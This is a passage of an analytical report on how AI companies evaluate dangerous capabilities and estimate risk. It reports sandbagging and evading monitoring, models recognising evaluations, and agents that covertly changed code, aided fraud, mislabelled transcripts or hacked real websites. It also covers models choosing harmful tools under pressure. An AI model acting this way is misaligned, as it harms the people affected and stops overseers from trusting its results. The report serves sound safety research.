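Comparing the model with people doesn't solve the problem either, because different tests use different groups of people. Cyber testers use professionals, while the laboratory trial used beginners. In the summer of 2025, the best models far outscored PhD-level experts on biology troubleshooting questions but gave novices no detectable advantage in completing laboratory work. Someone could call that generation of models superhuman or nearly useless in biology, depending on which measure they chose.

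Rates of progress are hard to compare across domains because task length can keep doubling for as long as testers can find longer tasks, while a success rate cannot exceed 100%. A chart of task lengths will therefore tend to look more alarming than a chart of exam scores, even if the underlying skills are improving equally fast. AISI's estimate that cyber task lengths double every 4.7 months is no reason to think that cyber capabilities are advancing faster than those in biology, where nobody measures progress by task length.

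Additional expected harm, which Google's thresholds mention, is in principle a common unit, and the regulator could try to estimate it for each domain. To use invented numbers, suppose 1,000 cyberattackers each attack once a year, their chance of success rises by 10 percentage points, and each success causes $10 million in damage. The additional damage would be $1 billion a year. If there were one attempted biological attack a year, its chance of success rose by 3 percentage points, and a success killed a million people, there would be 30,000 additional expected deaths a year. If such an attempt happened only once in a thousand years, there would be 30 a year.

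A capability test can estimate at most one of these numbers, the rise in the chance of success, and the regulator would still have to decide how to weigh money against lives. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cyber and treated it as High in biology, but it defined those levels separately for each domain. Someone who thinks a pandemic would be far worse than any cyberattack could accept both ratings and still worry more about Astra's biology capabilities.

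## Whether the domains are separate: general ability, shared skills and combinations

Scores in different units can still rise and fall together. For example, someone who knows a child's height can make a fair guess at the child's weight. Similarly, one general ability might drive a model's performance in cyber, biology, persuasion and autonomy. If so, separate assessments of the four domains would all measure that same ability, and a developer could test it once and work out the results for each domain.

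The objection needs a careful answer, because models' scores on ordinary benchmarks behave very much as it predicts.

### The evidence for a general factor

To look for a general ability, researchers collect many models' scores on many benchmarks. They then calculate the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. In practice, this component accounts for most of the variation. If scores on the different benchmarks were unrelated, the first component of ten benchmarks would account for little more than a tenth.

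Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found this in their 2024 work on "observational scaling laws", where the first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation across about 100 models with public weights. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, compared AI safety benchmarks with a general capabilities score and found that around half were closely related to it. The benchmark for weaponisation risk gives a model a higher safety score for knowing less about weapons, so its significant negative correlation with general capability means that generally stronger models tended to know more.

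Three papers from 2026 point the same way. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the first component accounted for 90%, though with only 19 models and five benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, which used a snapshot of frontier models, it accounted for 79.4%. That share is an average of squared correlations, so a typical benchmark there had a correlation of about 0.89 with the first component (the square root of 0.794). By comparison, the general factor in human intelligence tests typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation.

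Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on a single scale. Each model *m* has a capability C and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the predicted score is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number accounted for 81% of the variation on average, and on those with more than 25 it accounted for 71%. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

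The same number also predicted METR's time horizons, accounting for 85% of the variation in their logarithms, compared with a median of 62% for 18 individual benchmarks. METR's measure of autonomy may therefore be fairly close to a measure of general ability.

It is less clear what the general factor is. It might be one ability that a model applies to everything. It might also arise because developers tend to improve everything at once. A larger model with more training data will probably do better at both history and algebra, even if the two skills have nothing else in common. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) interprets the first component in this second way, as a likely proxy for model size.

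The choice of benchmarks also matters. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* treats its 75% figure partly as a criticism of current testing, since many popular benchmarks seem to measure the same thing. Most of them are exams in subjects like mathematics, programming and general knowledge, which have little in common with changing a voter's mind or coaching a novice through a laboratory procedure. Across the ten models in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2026 update, ranks in hacking and persuasion were almost uncorrelated.

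Even among the exams, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming benchmark and a hard test of general knowledge. However, some of its correlations are based on as few as five models. If this is one of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.87 to 0.89, which includes both strong negative and strong positive correlations.

### What a correlation of 0.9 leaves unexplained

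Suppose scores on a cyber test have a correlation of 0.9 with general ability and a standard deviation of 15 points. General ability then accounts for 0.9² = 81% of the variance in the scores. The remaining 19% corresponds to a standard deviation of 15 × √0.19, or about 6.5 points. Assuming a normal distribution, about 6% of models whose general ability predicts a score of 50 would score above 60. If the threshold were 60, a developer who relied on the general measure would miss these models.

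The correlation also shrinks among models of similar strength. A correlation like 0.9 usually comes from comparing weak models with strong ones, just as height predicts basketball skill much better in the general population than among professional players. Suppose the standard deviation of general ability among the leading models is a quarter of what it is among all models, while the variation from other factors stays the same. General ability then contributes 0.9² × (1/4)² ≈ 0.05 to the variance, and the other factors contribute 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The correlation falls to √(0.05 / 0.24), or about 0.46, and general ability accounts for only about a fifth of the variance among the leading models.

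A quarter is a moderate assumption, because on Ho and colleagues' scale the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, while GPT-5 and Claude 2.0 were 1.25 units apart. Companies make their hardest threshold decisions about models in that top group. But the argument shouldn't be pushed too far, since *One Capability or Many?* still found a dominant factor in its snapshot of frontier models. How much the correlation shrinks depends on how similar the models are and which tests are used.

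Some of the leftover variation may come from what each company trains for. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general score predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things. This matters for dangerous capabilities because a model trained heavily on code could have more cyber skill than its general score suggests.

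Domain tests would still be necessary even if general ability correlated perfectly with ability in every domain. A developer could use general scores to rank models in each domain, but would need domain tests to find the level of general ability at which a model starts to be useful to someone making a pathogen. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum post on capability indices, points out that benchmarks are much better at ranking models than at measuring how far apart they are. A small difference in score could reflect a very large difference in real capability, or the reverse. For a task such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero might be transformative.

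### Removing one capability and keeping the rest

Researchers have, to some extent, removed models' skill in biology without damaging their skills in other domains. This would be impossible if one ability drove every domain.

One method is unlearning, in which further training disrupts what a finished model knows about a subject. Li and colleagues published an unlearning method in 2024 together with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The method reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the biology questions from about 64% to 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The model's score on MMLU, the broad exam, fell by about one percentage point. But this sort of unlearning tends to be shallow, and a modest amount of fine-tuning can restore much of the knowledge.

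In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from acquiring the knowledge in the first place. They filtered documents about dangerous biology out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about dangerous biology and about as well on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood.

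These results show that a model can lack knowledge of dangerous biology while performing normally on everything else, which a single general ability could not explain. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, so a search tool might restore some of what the filter had removed. A much larger model might also work out missing facts from ordinary biology.

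Later tests on specialised biological models were less encouraging. Some developers of models trained on genetic sequences leave out data on viruses that could harm people. Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that fine-tuning could quickly restore some of the excluded knowledge.

The domains differ in how far they depend on general ability. Biology depends on specialised facts more than the others do, and filtering training data removes facts. Cyber would probably be harder to separate this way, because finding flaws in software draws on the same knowledge as writing and repairing it, so filtering out everything useful to an attacker would also leave the model poor at programming. Persuasion seems to be separable in the other direction, in that it can be increased without a matching increase in general ability,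 since AISI trained small models to be as persuasive as much larger ones.

### The perplexity dispute

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should use one number, perplexity, as a shared measure of progress and a basis for limits. He argued that a modern model's intelligence comes from one simple process, training it to predict (or, equivalently, compress) a very large body of data, and that the many techniques that go into the model mostly harness that intelligence.

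Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability p to the token that comes next, and −ln p is called the "surprise" for that token. The average surprise is the log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss, and perplexity is e raised to that power. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity would be 0.69 and its perplexity would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning.

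*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% to a little over 45%. While this seemingly small change took place, the models progressed from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and then to results on open mathematical problems.

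In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has been falling by about 0.156 a year since February. At the newer rate, it would fall from 0.80 to 0.70 in about eight months. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70.

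He admits that he does not know what those capabilities will be, and that perhaps nobody is testing for them today. This is his best argument for a general measure such as perplexity, which, like a compute threshold, does not depend on a list of known dangers. Perplexity also reflects gains in training efficiency, which a compute threshold does not, as a METR researcher noted in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

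Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example with a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He did not say where the first limit should be. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued more broadly for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

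Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 and published the company's pretraining loss curve. He called pretraining loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The first problem with a limit on loss is that it misses capability gained through reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, states that GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but Anthropic's general capability score was 127 for GPT-4o and 142.5 for o1. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that o3's loss was roughly the same as GPT-4o's, so perplexity would have missed the 22-point difference between them.

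Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. Ivanov describes an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, where a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could be as capable as you like in other respects. Tests of dangerous capabilities have a similar weakness, since a model can do badly on purpose. But a high perplexity could hide dangerous skills in every domain at once, rather than in a single tested domain such as biology.

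The third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and, according to 凤凰网科技, has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

OpenAI's data support the first objection. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexities, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 must have come from later stages of training, and anyone tracking only perplexity would have missed most of it.

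Comparing models from different companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the average surprise per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total surprise of 130. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.0. If the other splits it into 180, its log-perplexity is 0.72, which makes it look far more advanced even though it isn't. Developers could fix this by dividing the total surprise by the number of characters instead. They would also have to agree on the text, since OpenAI used a fairly small sample from its own codebase.

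Ivanov tried to estimate how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. He used 19 reasoning models with public weights, from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best such models overall. This suggests that a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, to about 52% of normal (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over to closed models, especially if a cap leads companies to put more effort into other methods.

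The estimate doesn't refute Pachocki's proposal, since halving the speed of progress might be well worth doing. But it is a strong reason not to use perplexity to decide whether a particular model is dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity. A company whose model reached 0.70 couldn't tell from that number whether it needed a filter for biology questions or tighter permissions for its agents.

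Neither side proposes replacing domain tests. Pachocki wants other measurements alongside perplexity, and shared norms for evaluating the models. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Of these three, only overall capability is a general measure.

### Skills that several domains share

Capabilities in different domains can rise together because they draw on the same skills. An agent that attacks a network, orders laboratory supplies or runs a set of fake accounts has to plan, use tools and recover from mistakes. An agent that completes each step correctly 95% of the time and cannot recover from a failed step will finish a 10-step task 60% of the time (0.95^10), a 32-step task 19% of the time and a 100-step task less than 1% of the time. If better planning raises its reliability to 98% per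 step, those figures become 82%, 52% and 13%.

The second of these tasks is as long as AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. A model could go from usually failing such an attack to usually completing it without learning anything new about hacking. The same improvement would help it with long tasks in every other domain, with the greatest proportional gains on the longest tasks. A developer who gives a model better tools, or trains it to plan better for office work, therefore has reason to repeat the dangerous capability tests in every domain.

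Situational awareness can also make results misleading, because a model that recognises a test may behave unusually well or deliberately do badly. AISI reported in December 2026 that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can have this thought and still try its best, so the figure is not evidence that Mythos 5.2 hid anything. But OpenAI found with Astra that a model may be able to underperform undetected if someone pushes it to evade monitoring. Pachocki also expects models to become more aware of evaluations as their perplexity falls.

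Using many tests helps less when a model can recognise that it is being tested, because the tests may all miss the same capability. If four tests each had a 10% chance of missing a dangerous capability, and their errors were independent, all four would miss it only one time in 10,000. But if the errors all came from the model recognising that it was being tested, all four would miss it 10% of the time, and a fifth test of the same kind would hardly help.

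A measure of general ability might help evaluators spot unexpectedly low scores. In the earlier example, the part of a cyber score that general ability didn't explain had a standard deviation of 6.5 points. If a model's general ability predicted a score of 70 and it scored 45, the result would be almost four standard deviations below the prediction. The model might be holding back, the testers might have used poor tools, or the developer might have filtered the relevant knowledge out of its training data. Evaluators could at least look for the reason before accepting the score.

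### Two capabilities that suffice together

Separate thresholds can fail even when every test is accurate. Suppose an attacker wants to steal patient records from a hospital. They first have to trick an employee into revealing a password, then get from that employee's account to the records. Without a model's help, their chance of success is 5% at each step, so their overall chance is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

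| What the model helps with | Tricking an employee | Reaching the records | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| The first step only | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| The second step only | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Both steps | 60% | 50% | 30% |

Now suppose that the developer considers a 10% chance of success unacceptable, and that its specialists test persuasion and cyber separately. The persuasion team finds that the model raises the chance of success to 3%, and the cyber team finds that it raises it to 2.5%. Each team correctly concludes that its own capability is below the threshold. But a model with both capabilities raises the chance to 30%, because the improvements multiply. The first makes the attack 12 times as likely to succeed and the second makes it 10 times as likely, for a combined factor of 120. (All of these numbers are invented.)

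Real thresholds might miss this model for the simpler reason that each step it takes is too modest to reach them. Google's threshold for manipulation concerns substantial changes in beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, and getting one tired receptionist to give up a password is modest by that standard. OpenAI's threshold for cyber concerns hardened targets or large-scale operations, and using an ordinary account to explore an ordinary network is modest by comparison.

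Evaluators cannot test every combination of skills. Four domains have six pairs, which is manageable, but 20 separate skills have 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. Evaluators can use threat models to choose which combinations to test. If specialists have described the attack on the hospital step by step, evaluators can test the whole sequence and measure how often it succeeds. AISI's cyber ranges do something like this for the steps within one domain, but a test that crossed domains would also need people to play the employees.

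The two capabilities also do not have to come from the same model. An attacker could use one company's model to write the messages and another's to explore the network. Each company would see only half of the attack, and neither could discover the combination by testing its own model more thoroughly. A government institute that tests models from several companies is better placed to notice it.

### Why automated AI research multiplies the other risks

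An attack that combines persuasion and hacking depends on what models can do today, but a model that automates AI research can change what later models can do in every domain. The companies therefore treat the ability to automate AI research separately.

One effect of automated research is that companies have less time to prepare. Suppose a company expects its models to reach its biology threshold in two years and needs 18 months to build adequate safeguards, which leaves six months to spare. If automated research doubles the pace of progress, models will reach the threshold in one year, six months before the safeguards are ready. Automated research might also speed up work on safeguards, but probably not all of it, because some steps take a fixed amount of time, such as a laboratory trial in which novices spend eight weeks learning to grow cells.

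If models gained twice as much between assessments, a company would also have to lower its alert thresholds or test twice as often, in every domain.

Faster research would also spread capabilities more widely. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold in a normal year, two years of progress in a single year would improve it 36-fold. A capability that took 10^26 operations to train at the start of that year would take about 2.8 × 10^24 at the end, which many more developers could afford.

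The multiplier would probably differ between domains. Automated researchers can improve models fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as breaking into a test machine. Improving a model's advice on laboratory work would be harder, because somebody has to run the experiment to learn whether the advice was good. Automated research could therefore push cyber capabilities even further ahead of biological ones, and a single measure of how much progress had sped up would not show this.

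The current size of the multiplier is also hard to establish. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide up their computing power. But the share of research done by AI does not measure how much faster the whole process has become. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had much better access than most outsiders get, but still found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine that evidence.

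The sevenfold faster fall in OpenAI's perplexity is similarly ambiguous. AI research assistants may have contributed to it, but so may larger training runs or more code in the training data. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured perplexity. Ivanov found that the choice of text made little difference in his own sample, which weakens that explanation without ruling it out. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. A company that waits for clear proof of acceleration may get it only after its models have passed several of its other thresholds, so it makes sense to act on weaker evidence for this threshold than for the others.

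## What a capability finding leaves out of a risk estimate

A company can correctly assess every capability of its model, including those that combine several skills, and still not know how much harm to expect from it. Two models with the same score pose very different risks if one runs behind filters and anyone can download the other. Estimating risk also requires facts about attackers, safeguards and consequences, and testing the model supplies few of these.

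### Risk as a sum over threat models

One way to combine them is to work out each threat model separately and add up the results:

risk = Σ (chance of an attempt × chance that it succeeds × harm if it does)

The chance of success depends on the model's capability and the safeguards around it. If several attempts a year are likely, the estimate uses the expected number of attempts instead of the chance of one attempt. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) uses the same idea to prioritize threats. It defines expected damages as the probability of each potential harm times its size, summed over all the harms, though Anthropic sometimes only reasons informally about which threats would score highest.

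In a hypothetical example, ten plotters a year try to make a weapon, and each success kills 1,000 people. Model X is more capable than Model Y, but its developer keeps the weights private, and its filters stop 95% of the plotters from getting useful help. Model Y's weights are public.

| | Model X: stronger, guarded | Model Y: weaker, open |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of success without AI | 1% | 1% |
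| Chance of success with the model's full help | 11% | 4% |
| Share of plotters who get that help | 5% | 100% |
| Average rise in the chance of success | 0.5 points | 3 points |
| Deaths per success | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Added expected deaths a year | 50 | 300 |

Y adds six times as many expected deaths as X. A capability evaluation would still make X look more than three times as dangerous, because it helps estimate only the chance of success, which X raises by 10 percentage points and Y by 3. X might also be the only one to cross a capability threshold.

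The comparison depends on X's weights staying private. If thieves published them, all ten plotters would get full help and X would add 1,000 deaths a year. X would become the riskier model if the chance of such a leak were above about 26%. The capability finding is still needed to estimate how much harm would follow if the developer's safeguards failed.

### From a trial result to a number of deaths

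Righetti (2025) tried to fill in the formula with real estimates in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report published by the research organisation GovAI. The report covers one threat model, in which a lone attacker or a very small group engineers a virus that causes an epidemic. Righetti multiplied six estimates: how many people have a given level of training, what share of them could make the virus in a laboratory, what share would still be caught or stopped, what share would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill.

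Righetti then asked what would change if AI crossed two thresholds. The first is met if, in a randomised trial, AI enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. The second is met if a panel of experts judges AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. If AI crossed both and developers added no safeguards, Righetti estimates that the chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1% a year. That increase would mean 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion in damage.

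The number of people able to engineer a virus would rise elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic would rise only about sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people would not be laboratory biologists, and Righetti assumes they are less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. But Righetti also assumes they would try twice as often as they would have without AI, presumably because more people attempt a project that looks achievable. A capability can therefore change the chance of an attempt as well as the chance of success, and multiplying the current number of attempts by the future success rate would miss the change in attempts.

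Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions) reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates in a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute helped to run. Their median estimate was a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, or from 2,000 expected deaths to 8,000. This is fairly close to Righetti's result, but the reviewers were responding to Righetti's model, so their agreement is weaker support than eleven independent estimates would have been. Their estimates of expected deaths after the thresholds were crossed ranged from 550 to 250,000 a year. People at opposite ends of that range could accept the same trial result and reasonably want very different policies.

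The 2025 laboratory trial gives some idea of where models stood on the first threshold. A rough 95% confidence interval for the models' effect on the share of novices who completed the core tasks runs from −9 to +6 percentage points, which excludes a 10-point rise. However, the participants were mostly undergraduates rather than graduates, and today's models are stronger.

Anthropic has made a similar calculation for new kinds of biological weapon made by well-resourced groups. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the company's second Risk Report, from August 2026, gives the ranges. Anthropic put the chance that a given actor makes a serious attempt at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5–20% per decade. At the top of all three ranges, the chance for one actor is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2,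 or 1 in 500. Anthropic's overall estimates ran from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the ranges if there are about ten such actors.

The high end of the estimate is 400 times the low end, and a perfect capability evaluation would reduce the uncertainty in only the middle factor. thezvi thinks the figures for attempts and use are too low, given the history of state weapons programmes and laboratory accidents. Better tests of Claude could not settle that disagreement, because it is about how governments and terrorists behave.

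### Propensity: when the model makes the attempt

If the worry is that the model itself will attack, the chance of an attempt depends on its propensities. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure these separately from capability. Each model acted as an agent in a simulated workplace and could finish its task with either a safe tool or one that broke a rule or risked serious harm. Both tools were simulated, so a model could use them without any skill in biology or hacking.

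The researchers told the model that the safe and harmful tools would achieve the same result, and explicitly warned it against using the harmful one. But the safe tool returned an error message whenever the model called it correctly. The researchers then applied one of six kinds of pressure, at increasing levels: a deadline, a financial incentive, a shortage of resources, a threat to the model's continuation, a chance to gain more autonomy or power, or suggestions about whether anyone was evaluating it. The benchmark has 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, self-proliferation, biology and chemistry, and combining each with the six pressures gives 5,874 tasks.

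Of the four models that Sehwag and colleagues examined most closely, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest propensity score under pressure, 79.0%, and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest. When the researchers gave the harmful tools innocent-sounding names, without changing what the tools did or the warnings about them, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. This suggests that the model had been reacting more to alarming words than to the consequences. Across models, general capability was only weakly related to propensity, so a developer can't infer one from the other.

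These scores do not estimate how often the models would do such things in ordinary use. The safe tool never worked, so a model could finish its task only by breaking the rule, and choosing the harmful tool might have reflected persistence rather than a tendency to cause harm. A model that recognized the simulation might also have behaved differently than it would in real use. The benchmark is better evidence of how models compare and which conditions weaken their restraint.

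Later work has moved towards more realistic settings. In July 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described four kinds of failure by agents in high-stakes simulations. The agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence what would happen later, and coached whistleblowers. These are case studies, so they show that the behaviour is possible but don't measure how often it occurs.

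Real incidents show the stubbornness that PropensityBench may have detected. After Claude models broke into outside systems during cyber tests in 2026, Anthropic examined their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the transcript to make that evidence more obvious, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned but narrow, because the models were trying throughout to solve the assigned exercise.

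Companies already consider propensity in their decisions. When a Google model reaches the Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness, Google can accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities that would lead to significant harm. In its August report, Anthropic divided the risk from misalignment into the probability that a problem occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. thezvi agrees that multiplying these factors gives the right answer but doubts that anyone can measure them.

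### Who has access, and how often they use it

A rare propensity can matter a great deal in a model that runs millions of times. According to thezvi, Anthropic's review of its tests found 141,006 runs in which a model had unintended access to the internet, and three incidents in which a model hacked a real website, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, a million similar runs would produce about 21 break-ins, but a developer who tested the model 1,000 times would probably see none. The rate in ordinary use is presumably much lower, because most ordinary use is nothing like a hacking exercise, but the number of runs is also much higher.

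For misuse, the equivalent question is how many people try. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, influence operations, fraud and biological misuse. These cases show that people do try, but they are a poor count of attempts. Anthropic can report only what it noticed on its own services, so anyone who downloaded an open model instead would not appear.

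Access can also change without anyone deciding to change it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed in August that for eleven months its biological weapons classifiers had not screened traffic from contractors giving feedback on its models. The traffic was labeled as internal use. thezvi puts the number of contractors at roughly 50,000.

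A safeguard that Anthropic thought was in place was missing for one group of users, who were contractors. No capability evaluation would have revealed this gap, because the models' capabilities had not changed. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic responded by raising its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". The contractors were probably unlikely to want a weapon, which limits the harm. According to thezvi, Anthropic was more worried that other gaps of this kind might exist.

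### Marginal risk and the excuse it offers

In the invented example, model X added 50 expected deaths a year on the assumption that plotters stopped by its filters had no other model to use. If model Y is already public, those plotters will use Y. X then helps only the 5% who get past its filters, and it raises their chance of success to 11% from 4% instead of from 1%. X's marginal risk is 10 × 0.05 × 0.07 × 1,000, or 35 deaths a year.

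This is the right figure for a developer deciding whether to release X, because holding a model back prevents only the harm that would not have happened anyway. But the comparison must reflect what people would actually manage without the model. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio describes a "stark qualitative difference" between getting a complete answer to a typed question and searching, probably unsuccessfully, for the pieces. Information that is technically available online may therefore be a weaker baseline than it sounds.

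Google considers marginal risk when deciding whether to release a model with dangerous misuse capabilities. It reasons that the release probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. It can also accept weaker security for the model's weights if that security at least matches that of similar models. For automated AI research and misalignment, Google does not list other companies' models among the considerations for deployment. That seems right, because a rival's badly behaved agent doesn't make Google's own agents safer inside Google.

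The argument is flawed because every company can use it at once. Suppose five companies offer equally helpful models with equally weak safeguards, and together the models cause 100 deaths a year. If any one company withdrew its model, plotters would switch to the other four, and the deaths would stay at 100. Each company can truthfully claim that its marginal risk is about zero, even though the industry is responsible for 100 deaths. Standards can also slip gradually. If each new release may be 5% riskier than the riskiest model on the market, ten releases in a row could raise the risk by 63%.

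Anthropic responds by estimating both the risk its systems add to that from other developers' systems and the risk that would exist if every developer had models and practices like its own. In the example, the second estimate would be 100 deaths however many rivals there were. Under its current policy, Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. If the industry's risk is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because of the argument that it adds little, it must also explain how it compares with competitors and what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. When that argument plays a major role, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. These requirements make it visible when Anthropic uses the argument as an excuse,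 but don't prevent it from doing so.

### Anthropic's move from tiers to Risk Reports

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The original policy implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not provide the safeguards required by an AI Safety Level. The new policy keeps capability thresholds but no longer attaches a fixed list of controls to future ones, an approach the company now considers too rigid. At each threshold, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

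Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons when it announced the change. First, its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, especially in biology, where models passed the quick tests but the slower studies were inconclusive and came out after stronger models had appeared. Second, governments had been slow to act. Third, one company might not be able to implement the strictest safeguards alone, since RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic also argued in the policy itself that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

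*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, also reports that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one of the higher thresholds, because crossing one would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This is a general weakness of thresholds that a company judges for itself. The more burdensome the consequences of a finding, the more tempting it is for the company to order another test or read the wording more narrowly, and outsiders may end up with a false picture of what the model can do.

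The new policy therefore separates describing the risk from deciding what to do about it. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that covers all its publicly deployed models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. For each threat model, the report describes the evidence on capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. Anthropic then assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals and grades its own progress against them.

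Williams and Freund's first reaction was rather negative. They think dropping the implied pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because a public report that admits high risk would attract much less attention than a broken promise. Other companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's and may now weaken them without adding the new reports. Anthropic still writes the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund argue that if the real problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

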